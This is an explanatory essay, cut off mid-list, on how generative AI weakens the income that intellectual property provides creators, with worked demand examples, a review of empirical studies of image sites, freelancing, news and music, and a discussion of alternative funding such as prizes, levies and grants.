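# What could replace intellectual property as an incentive if AI erodes creators' income

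## What intellectual property pays for, and how AI can weaken it

Intellectual property is a set of legal rights over what people write, compose, design and invent. Copyright covers books, songs, films, photographs, journalism and software; patents cover inventions. Both give the owner exclusivity, the legal right to stop others from copying or using a work or invention. This lets the owner charge for it, and the income is meant to pay for making it. Since the early 2020s, AI companies have sold systems that learn from enormous collections of human work and then produce text, images and music. Some of the people whose work trained these systems now compete with their output. If that competition pushes a creator's income below what a work costs to make, exclusivity no longer covers the cost, and the work won't be made unless it is funded another way.

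Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave what is still the standard account of why people need intellectual property to make a living from information but not from, say, making chairs. Information is costly to produce and very cheap to pass on. Once it exists, the efficient price is the cost of passing it on, since a higher price turns away people who would have gained from it and saves nothing. But at that price the producer never earns back the cost of producing it. Without legal protection, the producer can't simply sell it on the open market either, because the first buyer can copy it at little or no cost and become a competitor. Arrow also noted that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth before they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay.

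Arrow's argument about invention applies almost unchanged to novels and songs. Economists call such works public goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Lutes (2025), the US Copyright Office's chief economist, explains in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* that the author bears a large fixed cost while the copier bears almost none. Without a legal barrier, the copier's entry drives the price down to the cost of one more copy, which is effectively zero for a digital file. Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, pointed out that copiers can also wait to see which books sell and copy only those, while publishers can't know in advance and must use the income from hits to cover their losses on flops.

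People with a stake in the outcome have made this argument for centuries. Long before the Statute of Anne, the English copyright act of 1710, the Stationers' Guild was warning that a copying competitor would undersell every original book until nobody published any, as Lunney (2026) recounts in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*. Landes and Posner came down in favour of copyright after considering several objections to this argument. Copying takes time, and the copy may be worse than the original. Professors publish more for salary and prestige than for royalties. English publishing also flourished for hundreds of years before 1710, though Landes and Posner answer that copying then made up a bigger share of a book's total cost, so the copier's advantage was smaller.

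Some people would create even without intellectual property. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) mentions novels that their writers never publish and inventions that never leave the garage. According to the paper, the incentive often matters at least as much for the steps after creation, such as filming the script or testing the drug, as for creation itself. This distinction matters when considering AI, which makes some of these steps much cheaper than others.

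### A book in numbers

Suppose a book would have 20,000 readers if it were free, and loses 1,000 of them for every dollar added to its price. The owner earns the most by charging $10, which brings in $100,000 from 10,000 buyers. (A price of $9 or $11 brings in $99,000.) Those buyers would have paid between $10 and $20 each, so together they gain $50,000 beyond what they pay. The other 10,000 readers would also have gained $50,000 in total if the book were free, and supplying them would have cost nothing. That lost $50,000 is the deadweight loss, the value lost when a price above the cost of a copy keeps out people who would have gained from using the work.

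The book cost 40 to write, so copyright works in this example. It brings about a book worth 200 to its potential readers, but a quarter of that value is lost because the book is sold under exclusive rights. Arrow wrote that, to the extent that a property right succeeds in earning money, "there is an underutilization of the information". The loss for real books has to be measured, and a 2009 Cato Institute article reports two somewhat different estimates of copyright's effect on book prices, depending on how each title is weighted. Strong protection for earlier works also makes later ones more expensive to create, because writers borrow plots and composers borrow chord progressions. Landes and Posner thought that past some point it could even reduce the number of works.

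Now suppose AI systems offer a partial substitute for the book, which lowers what each reader would pay by 8 dollars. Twelve readers would still want the book if it were free. The owner earns the most by charging 6 dollars, which brings in 36 dollars from 6 readers. That is less than the 40 dollars it costs to write the book, so an author who expects this writes something else, or nothing. Yet free access would have been worth 72 dollars in total to those twelve readers, so selling copies fails to fund a book that is worth more than it costs.

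| In thousands | Before AI | With AI substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Readers at a price of zero | 20 | 12 |
| Owner's best price (in single dollars) | 10 | 6 |
| Owner's income | 100 | 36 |
| Buyers' gain beyond the price | 50 | 18 |
| Deadweight loss | 50 | 18 |
| Value with free access | 200 | 72 |
| Cost of writing | 40 | 40 |

With demand of this shape, the most an owner can earn is always half of what free access would be worth. Sales can therefore cover the cost of a work if it is below half that value. A replacement for copyright income is useful when the cost falls between half the value and the whole value. For a book that costs 40, this happens when it has between about 9 thousand and a little under 13 thousand potential readers. With fewer than 9 thousand, the book would cost more than it is worth, so a subsidy would waste money.

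Readers who turned to AI benefit from it, so the drop from 200 to 72 isn't a loss in itself. But if the AI's answer came from the book, those readers still depend on somebody having written it, and 72 understates what would be lost without the book.

The cost of writing can fall as well. If AI tools let the author finish the same book for 30, an income of 36 is enough. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe a similar case in music. File-sharing sharply reduced music revenue around 2000, which on its own would have justified stronger protection. But software and online distribution also made it cheap to record and release an album, which had once cost roughly a million dollars. The net result was a boom in new music.

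Incentives can affect the flow of new works that people make each year, but not the stock of works that already exist. Protecting the revenue of an existing book may be fair to its author, but the economic case for exclusivity has always been that it encourages people to write new ones.

### How AI reaches the income

The eight-dollar fall could come about in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

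The most obvious way is by producing substitutes for creators' work. In a chapter of the volume that Lutes edited, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel describe a range of these. At one end, an AI system produces near-verbatim copies, which is piracy in effect. At the other, the output resembles no particular work but still replaces a sale, as when a recording artist who would have bought a song from a songwriter uses a cheap machine-made one that is good enough. Copyright is of little use against that because it protects particular expression, not ideas or styles. Not every such use costs a creator money, though, so the amount of AI use is a poor measure of lost sales. In the example, ten thousand readers were never going to pay 10 dollars, and if AI gives them something for free, the author loses nothing and some of the deadweight loss disappears.

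Training without payment takes no reader away by itself, but the creator misses a possible sale and the AI substitute for their work gets better. AI firms have gathered most of their training material by scraping it from the web without consent or compensation (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026, *Market Design for AI*). American law on the practice is unsettled, and much depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use and that its use of books from pirate websites was not. In a very similar case against Meta, another judge of the same court found fair use even for the pirated books, but added that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have changed the outcome.

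In a model by Dai and colleagues, a secure right to payment does not close this channel, because large AI firms have buying power and pay less than it would take to draw out the best work. The shortfall is worst for the most original creators, because the firms in the model want representative data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to a stock-photo site, that sells the work of a stronger and a weaker creator alongside images from an AI trained on both.

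- Without compensation, the platform has to keep the weaker creator selling, because if she quits she takes her data with her. So it prices human work low enough to preserve her customers.
- With compensation, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her on the platform. The platform then raises the price of human work, and the AI takes every one of her customers, although its own quality and price haven't changed.

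She ends up better off as a supplier of data, though no one buys her pictures, but consumers are worse off. This result depends on the assumption that the platform's AI can't earn anything without these creators' work. A company with a general-purpose model and the whole web to learn from has much less reason to keep any one of them in business, with or without a payment rule.

AI answers can also replace visits to the source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that most online publishers depend on advertising, so they lose revenue when readers don't visit. Google now places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above many of its search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had more than a thousand American users install a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. Where summaries appeared, clicks on ordinary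 results were 38% lower, and the users who lost the summaries were no less satisfied with their searches. Exclusive rights offer little protection here either, since a summary can restate a news report's facts without copying its wording.

Publishers also rarely use the power to refuse when they have it. On August 31, 2026, Google introduced a setting that lets a site leave its AI summaries without a penalty in ordinary search. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, followed 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so had the clearest record of refusing. A week later, more than 99.5% of them were still being cited, and there was no sign of a mass withdrawal by mid-November. Liu had to infer withdrawals from citations, and eleven weeks is a short time. Sites probably stay because leaving would mean losing the clicks they still get from the summaries and giving their place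 to a competitor. Each site is better off staying whatever the others do, so a right that each owner exercises alone won't raise anyone's income much.

The last channel is the volume of new works. Landes and Posner observed in 1989 that the more competing works there are, the lower the demand for any one of them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calls the AI version dilution, in which cheap books arrive faster than sales and top rankings can absorb them, and the average book earns less. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) find that new e-book releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that over half of the 2025 titles contain AI text. They also find that authors who were active before the increase have not cut back.

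AI can generate a large share of new music without taking a similar share of musicians' income. The streaming service Deezer says half of its new uploads are fully AI-generated, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports that those tracks draw only 1 to 2% of listening, and that Deezer classes 85% of that listening as fraudulent and pays no royalties on it. Streaming services generally divide revenue by share of plays, so AI-generated tracks reduce musicians' income only to the extent that they gain a share of plays, real or fake. Deezer has also kept more than 42 million of these tracks out of its recommendations so far, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

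### Why patents are different

A patent protects the working solution to a technical problem, while copyright protects only the wording, notes or image. A patent lasts at most 20 years from the application, whereas copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. But a patent also binds people who never saw the original. Someone who independently invents a patented device still infringes the patent, but independently writing the same sentence as someone else doesn't infringe copyright. A machine-made equivalent therefore threatens a patent holder less than a songwriter, unless the machine finds a different route to the same result.

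The main costs also differ between industries. Most of the cost of a novel is the writing, which AI makes cheap. Much of the cost of a drug comes after its discovery, in showing that it is safe and that it works. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a compound costs 10 million dollars and testing it costs 90 million. An AI that finds compounds at no cost cuts the total by a tenth. The company still has to spend the 90 million, and still needs some assurance that a rival won't copy the product once the tests succeed. Copying an invention is at least harder than copying a file. An older survey, cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, put the cost of imitation at about two-thirds of the cost of the original development.

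The weak spot for patents is therefore probably eligibility. Patent offices around the world have mostly refused to accept a machine as an inventor. If an AI system finds a promising compound with little human help, the compound may not be patentable, and then investors would have little reason to pay for trials. As in the book example, the compound could be worth more than it costs to develop but earn less than that cost. Here the missing money is for testing, and the sums are far larger.

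### Six other ways to pay

Arrow concluded in 1962 that an organization not guided by profit would have to finance part of invention, and that it would have difficulty deciding how much to spend and getting good value. He also remarked that an ideal socialist economy would completely separate the inventor's reward from any charge to users. Six schemes separate the two to some degree, and they differ mainly in when they pay and who judges the work.

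A prize is money that a sponsor, rather than buyers, pays a creator for a finished result. A grant is paid in advance, so the funder bears the risk that the work turns out badly or is never finished. Patronage is support that fans, foundations or public bodies choose to give a creator without buying exclusive rights. Under collective licensing, a collecting society licenses many creators' works together and shares out the money. The money can also come from a levy, which is a charge on a product such as access to an AI model. A data dividend pays people for the data or works that AI systems learn from, either equally or in proportion to what each contributed. An income floor is a regular payment that doesn't depend on what the recipient produces.

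## Measuring how much income and work has been lost

A replacement for copyright income should make up for what creators lose to AI, so that loss has to be measured. This means comparing what creators earn and produce now with what they would have earned and produced without AI. Researchers can't observe the latter directly, so they estimate it from people in similar work whom AI has barely affected. Comparing creators' income today with their income in 2021 would not isolate AI's effect, because many other things have changed since then.

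Researchers have to measure income and output separately, because one can change without the other. Established e-book authors, for instance, have not reduced their output despite the flood of AI titles. Some photographers stopped uploading pictures, but they had been giving those pictures away, so they lost no sales.

### The procedure, with invented numbers

1. Pick a group of creators whose market AI entered at a known date. List the members as of the day before, and keep following the ones who later quit.
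2. Find a comparison group that faces the same economy, and ideally uses the same website, but whose work AI can't easily imitate.
3. Check that the two groups rose and fell together for a good while before that date.
4. Record prices, orders, income and new works separately for both groups.
5. Subtract the comparison group's change from the first group's change. Economists call the result a difference-in-differences estimate.
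6. Count newcomers separately, especially those who use AI.

Suppose a website sells work by 1,000 illustrators and a smaller number of potters. After an image generator comes out, a researcher compares each group's monthly averages for the year before the release with those for the year after. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented monthly averages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
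| Illustrator's income | $2,000 | $1,500 | −25% |
| Potter's income | $1,800 | $1,620 | −10% |
| Illustrator's new works | 20 | 17 | −15% |
| Potter's new works | 10 | 9.5 | −5% |

The potters' income fell 10% for reasons unrelated to AI, so the illustrators' income would probably have fallen to $1,800 a month anyway. They earn $1,500, which is 17% less. By the same reasoning, they would have made 19 works, but they made 17, which is 11% fewer. A scheme that covered the whole drop since last year would pay each illustrator $500 a month, although AI probably caused only $300 of it.

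A common error is to blame AI for a decline that began before it. Suppose the illustrators' income had already been falling 5 percentage points a year faster than the potters', perhaps because clients were switching to cheap stock images. Then it would have reached $1,700 without AI, and the loss due to AI would be $200, or 12%. Such long declines do happen. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which pays British writers when others copy their work, found that the median income of full-time authors fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022. It collected the 2022 figure before ChatGPT came out.

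Ignoring new entrants who use AI is just as common, and it can make the loss look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 700 of them join the website and earn $1,000 a month each, while clients' total spending on illustration rises from $2 million to $2.2 million a month. The total shows no loss. The average across all 1,700 illustrators, however, has fallen 35% to about $1,300, which overstates the 25% fall among the original thousand.

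### Artists upload less where AI arrives

Image sites suit this method because every upload carries a date and the sites changed their policies abruptly. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studies DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that launched an image generator in November 2022 and by default put members' work into its training data. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies Unsplash, a free stock-photo site that released 25,000 images for training AI in the summer of 2020. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) examines Lofter, a Chinese site that launched an image generator in March 2023.

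*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large stock-image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images, except those of real brands, which it considered too legally risky. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after the company behind NovelAI released a generator for that style in October 2022.

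| Site | Group exposed to AI | Comparison group | Change in human uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt (Lin) | Digital artists who don't use AI | Craft artists, such as jewellers and doll makers | −21% |
| Unsplash (Peukert and colleagues) | 8,298 contributors with images in the AI dataset | 3,754 eligible contributors whose images Unsplash left out | −37% |
| Lofter (Huang and colleagues) | Creators on the site at the launch | Creators who had joined some months earlier, at the same point in their membership | More than −15% |
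| Stock-image marketplace (Goldberg and Lam) | 1,445 search terms open to AI images | 395 brand names closed to them | −20% |
| Pixiv (Kim and colleagues) | Illustrators | Comic artists | −10% |

In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a report for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) noted that the results were similar, at around 20%, but they look less similar now. The Unsplash drop is about one upload a month per contributor, which is 37% of the average but only about 16% when the researchers use logarithms, probably because that gives less weight to a few very heavy uploaders. The Lofter estimate was 40 to 50% in a 2023 draft but a little over 15% in the Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026).

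The Pixiv estimate is the lowest and the only one that covers every kind of creator on a very large site. Lin studied artists who had all appeared in DeviantArt's daily selection of featured work. Kim and colleagues found that the most productive 1% of illustrators cut back far more than the rest, and they think that studies of popular artists overstate the fall. Their own figure may be slightly low, since some AI images also appeared among the comics (4% of posts, compared with 22% of illustrations). A drop of between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair estimate for ordinary creators, with a larger drop among prolific ones.

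Fewer uploads don't necessarily mean that artists made fewer pictures. Among the 1,467 artists in Lin's sample who also posted on Instagram, the digital artists cut back on DeviantArt but not on Instagram, so they were apparently still working and sharing less on the site with the generator. The Unsplash photographers didn't post more on Instagram, so they hadn't moved their uploads there. They may have kept their photographs private or taken fewer. Anyone designing a replacement for copyright needs to know whether artists are making less or sharing less, because a subsidy for making pictures is mostly wasted on artists who make them anyway and keep them private.

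The number of images rose sharply over the same period. On the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, new images per month rose by 119% and the number of active contributors by almost 90%, but the number of contributors who made images without AI fell by 22%. Total sales rose by about 48% while sales of human-made images fell by about 32%, so counting only total uploads or sales would have hidden the decline in human-made work. On DeviantArt, the small minority of established artists who adopted AI published 55 to 60% more than before.

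### Money or resentment

According to Peukert's report, which covers all of these studies except the one on Pixiv, none of them can determine whether artists pull back because they expect to lose money. Several details suggest that lost sales are only part of the reason.

Uploads to Unsplash fell after it released its dataset, two years before good image generators were widely available, so at first AI pictures could not have been taking photographers' customers. Uploads fell further after August 2022, when generators such as Stable Diffusion came out, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. The affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps images out of AI training. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, which suggests that money mattered, but nobody asked the photographers why.

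Lofter took its generator offline two days after the launch and said it had not trained the tool on users' work, but uploads stayed down for at least six months. Only 7% of the complaints the researchers analysed were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about replacement, poor quality and copyright. Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese art site, banned AI images in February 2023, and its uploads rose for about two months before returning to normal. So artists seem to respond to what they infer from a site's policy about their future there, though a fear of being replaced is partly a fear about income.

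Expectations also mattered on the stock-image marketplace, where uploads of human-made images fell by about 14% in the six months between the new policy's announcement and the date it took effect.

The best evidence that AI images compete with human artists comes from Pixiv. After NovelAI launched, illustrations there attracted fewer bookmarks, which help artists find paying subscribers. Artists who linked to a commercial page cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 10.1% overall. Uploads also fell more among artists who drew characters from franchises with many AI images, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators began drawing from more franchises and avoiding the descriptive tags that AI users favoured. On DeviantArt, however, Lin found no sign that AI pictures drew viewers away from human artists.

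If lost sales are causing the fall, a payment could reverse it, but if artists are angry that companies train on their work without asking, they may care more about a right to refuse. Who holds the copyright may also matter. Lutes suggests that a recording artist may respond more to control over the work, and a record label more to money.

### What happened to pay

Commission sites record what artists earn, which the upload studies don't measure. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, compared anime-style commissions with other genres on a Chinese art site after a leak made anime images much cheaper to produce. They report that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

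Those can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They do fit together as changes in logarithms (−0.64 plus 1.21 is 0.57), which economists often quote as if they were percentages. On that reading, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. This approximation works for small changes but is badly misleading for large ones. Goldberg and Lam's introduction has the same problem, giving the 119% rise in images cited above as 78%.

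On either reading, clients spent more on anime art in total, and established artists kept most of the market. But an artist who now gets about half as much per picture has to sell nearly twice as many to earn the same amount, so many artists could have lost income even as total revenue rose.

Losses have been larger on general freelance sites. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job postings for work that AI could partly automate, such as writing and coding, with postings for more manual work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for the automatable work had fallen by about 21% relative to the others. Postings for image work fell by about 17% after image generators arrived. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork and found smaller losses among those in occupations exposed to AI, of about 2% in jobs and 5% in monthly earnings. A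 fall in postings doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in income, because freelancers can pick up other work.

The evidence on image work is mixed. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI (2023)* found that text-to-image tools had little impact across a wide range of jobs, and concluded that the tools of the time might not be powerful enough to have a larger effect. Peukert's report cites a 24% rise in demand for AI-related coding on one freelance site.

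National pay data show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compared American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. It found little evidence of lower earnings through 2023, and more mixed evidence on employment. These results are somewhat reassuring about the early years, but one of the two data sources is a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, and many artists work for themselves. The exposure measure is also based on language models, so it may miss the effect of image generators on illustrators. These pay studies are all of little use for judging 2026, when the tools are far better.

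### Stack Overflow and the news

Programmers answer one another's questions for free on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. The comparison is essential because the number of questions had already been falling for years. Nobody lost royalties, but Peukert points out that fewer questions mean fewer human answers for later AI systems to learn from.

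For news sites, visits are a rough stand-in for income, and studies of them appear to conflict. Google's AI summaries cut clicks by 38% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. But a 2025 study by Duch-Brown and colleagues, summarised by Peukert, found that after Google introduced the summaries in the United States, total traffic to news outlets there held steady relative to the European Union, where Google hadn't yet introduced them. When ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, visits to news sites rose, though readers looked at fewer pages per visit.

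Both results can be true. Suppose a site gets 40% of its visits from search, and a quarter of those searches show a summary. If clicks from those searches fall by 38%, the site loses about 4% of its visits, which is easy to miss in national totals. A site that relies on search to bring readers to explanatory articles could lose several times as much.

Peukert thinks AI could even expand the news market, and compares it with Google News, which lists headlines from many outlets. When Google closed the service in Spain, visits to news sites fell by 8% to 14%. The analogy is doubtful because a headline gives people a reason to click, while an AI summary often answers their question. Agarwal and Sen's later experiment is stronger evidence on clicks because it randomly assigned who saw the summaries.

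### Surveys and forecasts

The loss figures that reach newspapers and parliaments usually come from other sources, such as trade union surveys. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed writers, illustrators and translators, and 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI.

That is good evidence that people are worried and some evidence that they are losing money. But a translator whose client stops calling rarely knows whether the client turned to AI, found someone cheaper or cut the budget. People who have lost work are also more likely to fill in a survey about losing it. There is no comparison group either, so losses from a bad year for the whole trade can be mistaken for losses caused by AI. A better survey would collect income figures from the same people every year, starting before AI reached their trade, and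 include trades it hasn't reached.

Peukert notes that rights holders may believe they have lost more than they have, and so may invest less in new work. A survey of perceived losses could therefore help to predict output even when it does not measure income accurately.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, estimated in December 2024 that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Forecasters have to assume how much AI output people will buy and how much of it will replace human work. If AI music earns 10 billion euros in some future year and half of that replaces human music, creators lose 5 billion. If a tenth does, they lose 1 billion. (These sums are also invented.) The result depends heavily on the replacement share, which the difference-in-differences studies try to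 measure. The volume of AI output is a poor guide to that share, since Deezer has many AI tracks that are seldom played.

Collecting societies also have a stake in the answer, since they would handle many of the payments that such forecasts support. The forecast may still be right, but a legislator should ask what replacement share it assumes and compare that share with what studies of actual buyers have found.

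## Deciding which human work needs payment

Suppose a careful study finds that AI has cut illustrators' income by 17%. A government still doesn't know whether to replace the money. Some illustrators would draw as much as before, some clients are just as happy with AI pictures, and some drawing may be worth funding for reasons that have little to do with the picture. Three questions help to sort one kind of work from another:

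- Does output respond to pay? If people make about as much when their income falls, a payment brings few new works into existence. Economists call the work that exists only because of a payment its additionality. A payment with low additionality may still be fair, but it has to be defended as fairness.
- Does AI now supply the same thing? If it does, paying people to make it as well adds little.
- Does the human version have value beyond the product itself? Making it may teach the maker something that others later use, for example.

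### Does output respond to pay?

Governments usually change copyright because somebody lobbied for it, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from whatever prompted the lobbying. Wars have sometimes changed it for unrelated reasons. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) studies Italian opera during Napoleon's conquests. Lombardy and Venetia adopted France's copyright law in 1801, which gave composers exclusive rights for life and their heirs another ten years. Other Italian states came under French rule after 1804, when the new French legal code no longer included copyright. They had the same rulers and language as Lombardy and Venetia, but no copyright until the 1820s or later.

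Giorcelli and Moser report in *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?* that after Lombardy and Venetia gained copyright in 1801, the number of new operas there rose by 157% relative to the other Italian states. Without copyright, a composer earned money only on delivering an opera. With it, the composer could also charge theatres for every later performance, which gave composers a financial reason to write operas that would last. Operas written under copyright were also more likely to be performed at the Metropolitan Opera in New York a century or more later. However, only two states had copyright, so anything else that changed there after 1801 could have distorted the estimate.

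Lengthening a copyright that already exists does much less. When Italian states later extended their terms beyond the composer's life plus ten years, output fell, and few operas were still on stage late enough to benefit. An extension can matter when the starting term is short. Payments to British novelists nearly doubled after Britain lengthened its term in 1814, according to MacGarvie and Moser's *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*. But modern terms are very long. In 1998 the United States extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death. Suppose a book earns the same amount every year, its author dies 30 years after writing it, and the publisher discounts future income at 5% a year. The extra 20 years add about 1.3% to the book's value when the author finishes it. Most books sell less each year, so the true figure is lower. Readers pay the higher price for 20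 more years on every older book that was about to come out of copyright.

That higher price also discourages new work by other people. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied German science books whose copyrights the American government seized in 1942 and licensed to American publishers. The reprints cost 25% less on average. Citations by English-language authors rose by an additional 67% compared with citations in other languages and with similar Swiss books outside the programme, according to their Cato Institute brief. The effect of a lower price was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, where researchers also need a laboratory. The German books already existed, so the study can't show what copyright had done for their authors, but it suggests that a replacement for copyright income shouldn't raise the price of works that other creators build on.

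The evidence from recorded music seems to contradict the evidence from operas. Revenue fell by about a third after Napster, a file-sharing program, made it easy to copy songs for free, yet Joel Waldfogel reports on VoxEU that the quality of new music didn't fall. He measured quality with three indices. One counts how many albums and songs from each year appear on critics' "best of" lists, and NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012) says it covers 88 rankings and more than 16,000 works. The other two use radio play and sales. Old songs get less airtime than new ones, so he estimated how fast songs fade with age, then checked which years' songs held up better than their age predicted. The critics' index was falling before 2000 and was flat afterwards, while the other two rose. Nobody knows how much good music there would have been without Napster,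 but there was plainly no collapse. Waldfogel thinks the likely explanation is the fall in the cost of making and releasing music described earlier.

Indian cinema also lost revenue, but its costs fell less. Between 1985 and 2000, video parlours and local cable operators showed new films without paying for them. Telang and Waldfogel (2014), in *Piracy and New Product Creation*, found that a film of a given quality earned a third to a half less than before. The number of new films, which had grown steadily since 1960, fell markedly. They estimate a supply elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, so a 10% fall in revenue leads to 2% to 7% fewer films. They call their evidence of piracy circumstantial, but for designing incentives in response to AI, the cause of the lost revenue matters less than how producers responded to it.

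The elasticity gives a rough price for each extra work. Suppose creators make 100 works a year at $1,000 each, and a fund adds a $100 bonus to every work.

| Supply elasticity | Works made | Cost of bonuses | Cost per extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 | $10,200 | $5,100 |
| 0.7 | 107 | $10,700 | About $1,500 |

Either way, most of the money goes to works that would have been made without it. The hypothetical illustrators in the previous section, who lost 17% of their income and made 11% fewer pictures, have an elasticity of output to income of about 0.6. A funder could do much better than a flat bonus by paying for works that would otherwise go unmade, though these are hard to identify in advance.

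### People who work for other reasons

Many people write, program and answer questions without pay, for reputation, out of curiosity, or because they enjoy other people's company. AI can reduce this work too, by taking away those rewards.

decomp.dev tracked hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced in October 2026 that the site was closing because AI had broken the community. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a more limited change, in which the site hid its public index and stopped taking new projects but kept existing project pages.

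Encounter's complaints show how each motive can fail. Progress bars were a fun way to stay motivated when a fraction of a percent took real effort, but they became what Encounter called "a hollow numbers game". Nobody could keep track of which projects people led and which AI led, so a finished game was weaker evidence of anyone's skill. Outsiders copied half-finished projects, had AI complete them, and gave little back, which weakened the goodwill that kept people helping each other.

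Money would probably not fix this. Paying for each finished percentage point would attract more people like those already racing to finish with AI. Players have lost little, because the games are now easier to rebuild than ever. The hobbyists lost the activity itself, and only they know whether they would enjoy some other form of it.

### Does AI now supply the same thing?

The people to ask about which human work needs payment are those who use it. Would they accept an AI version at the same price if they knew AI had made it? Could they tell if it was wrong? Could AI still supply it if people stopped doing the work? A chatbot can rewrite a report of a council meeting very well, but it has nothing to rewrite if no reporter attended and nobody recorded the meeting.

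Mathematics is the clearest case of work that AI can now largely do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. He had worked on it with the company's model, Claude, for about six weeks. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community confirmed it. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). For more ordinary results, Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent one, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help.

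Nobody can own a theorem, so instead of royalties, mathematicians live on salaries and grants, which they win largely by publishing theorems. Mathematics is therefore a useful test of whether AI can weaken an incentive that doesn't depend on copyright.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of MIT's mathematics department, surveyed graduate students and postdocs about AI in autumn 2026. Their small departmental questionnaire spread, drawing 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation to do research, DeepTech reports. Over half of those who used AI in their research didn't like using it, but more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the top ChatGPT subscription, often because they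 feared falling behind others in publishing.

The people most worried about AI were probably the most likely to pass the questionnaire on, so 70% may be too high for the field. Respondents were also estimating how likely they were to continue after a doctorate or postdoc (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*), and people often change their minds about that. On the other hand, they answered before the Riemann proof came out.

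If fewer people become mathematicians, fewer people may understand theorems, even though the supply of theorems is unlikely to suffer. The Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines, and when it appeared nobody had yet had time to work out why it was true. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to spend more of their time on understanding, judgment, teaching and explanation, and they want universities to consider talks and discussion as well as papers when hiring. Even if AI becomes good at explaining its proofs, people will need to know enough to follow the explanations. A society that wants such people may therefore have to pay for their training even when it doesn't need their theorems.

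### What the human version adds

Some of the extra value of human work goes to the buyer. People pay to see a pianist play a piece that a recording would reproduce perfectly, and many readers of a memoir want its events to have happened to a real person. This value doesn't by itself justify public payment, because the people who enjoy it can pay for it.

The harder case is value that goes to people who aren't buying anything. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient learns about that patient, and also learns a little about the disease, which may reach other doctors. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of what happens to that second kind of learning when AI gives good advice. It works like this:

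1. Each person needs general knowledge (how the disease works) and particular knowledge (what is wrong with this patient). Particular knowledge is useless without the general kind.
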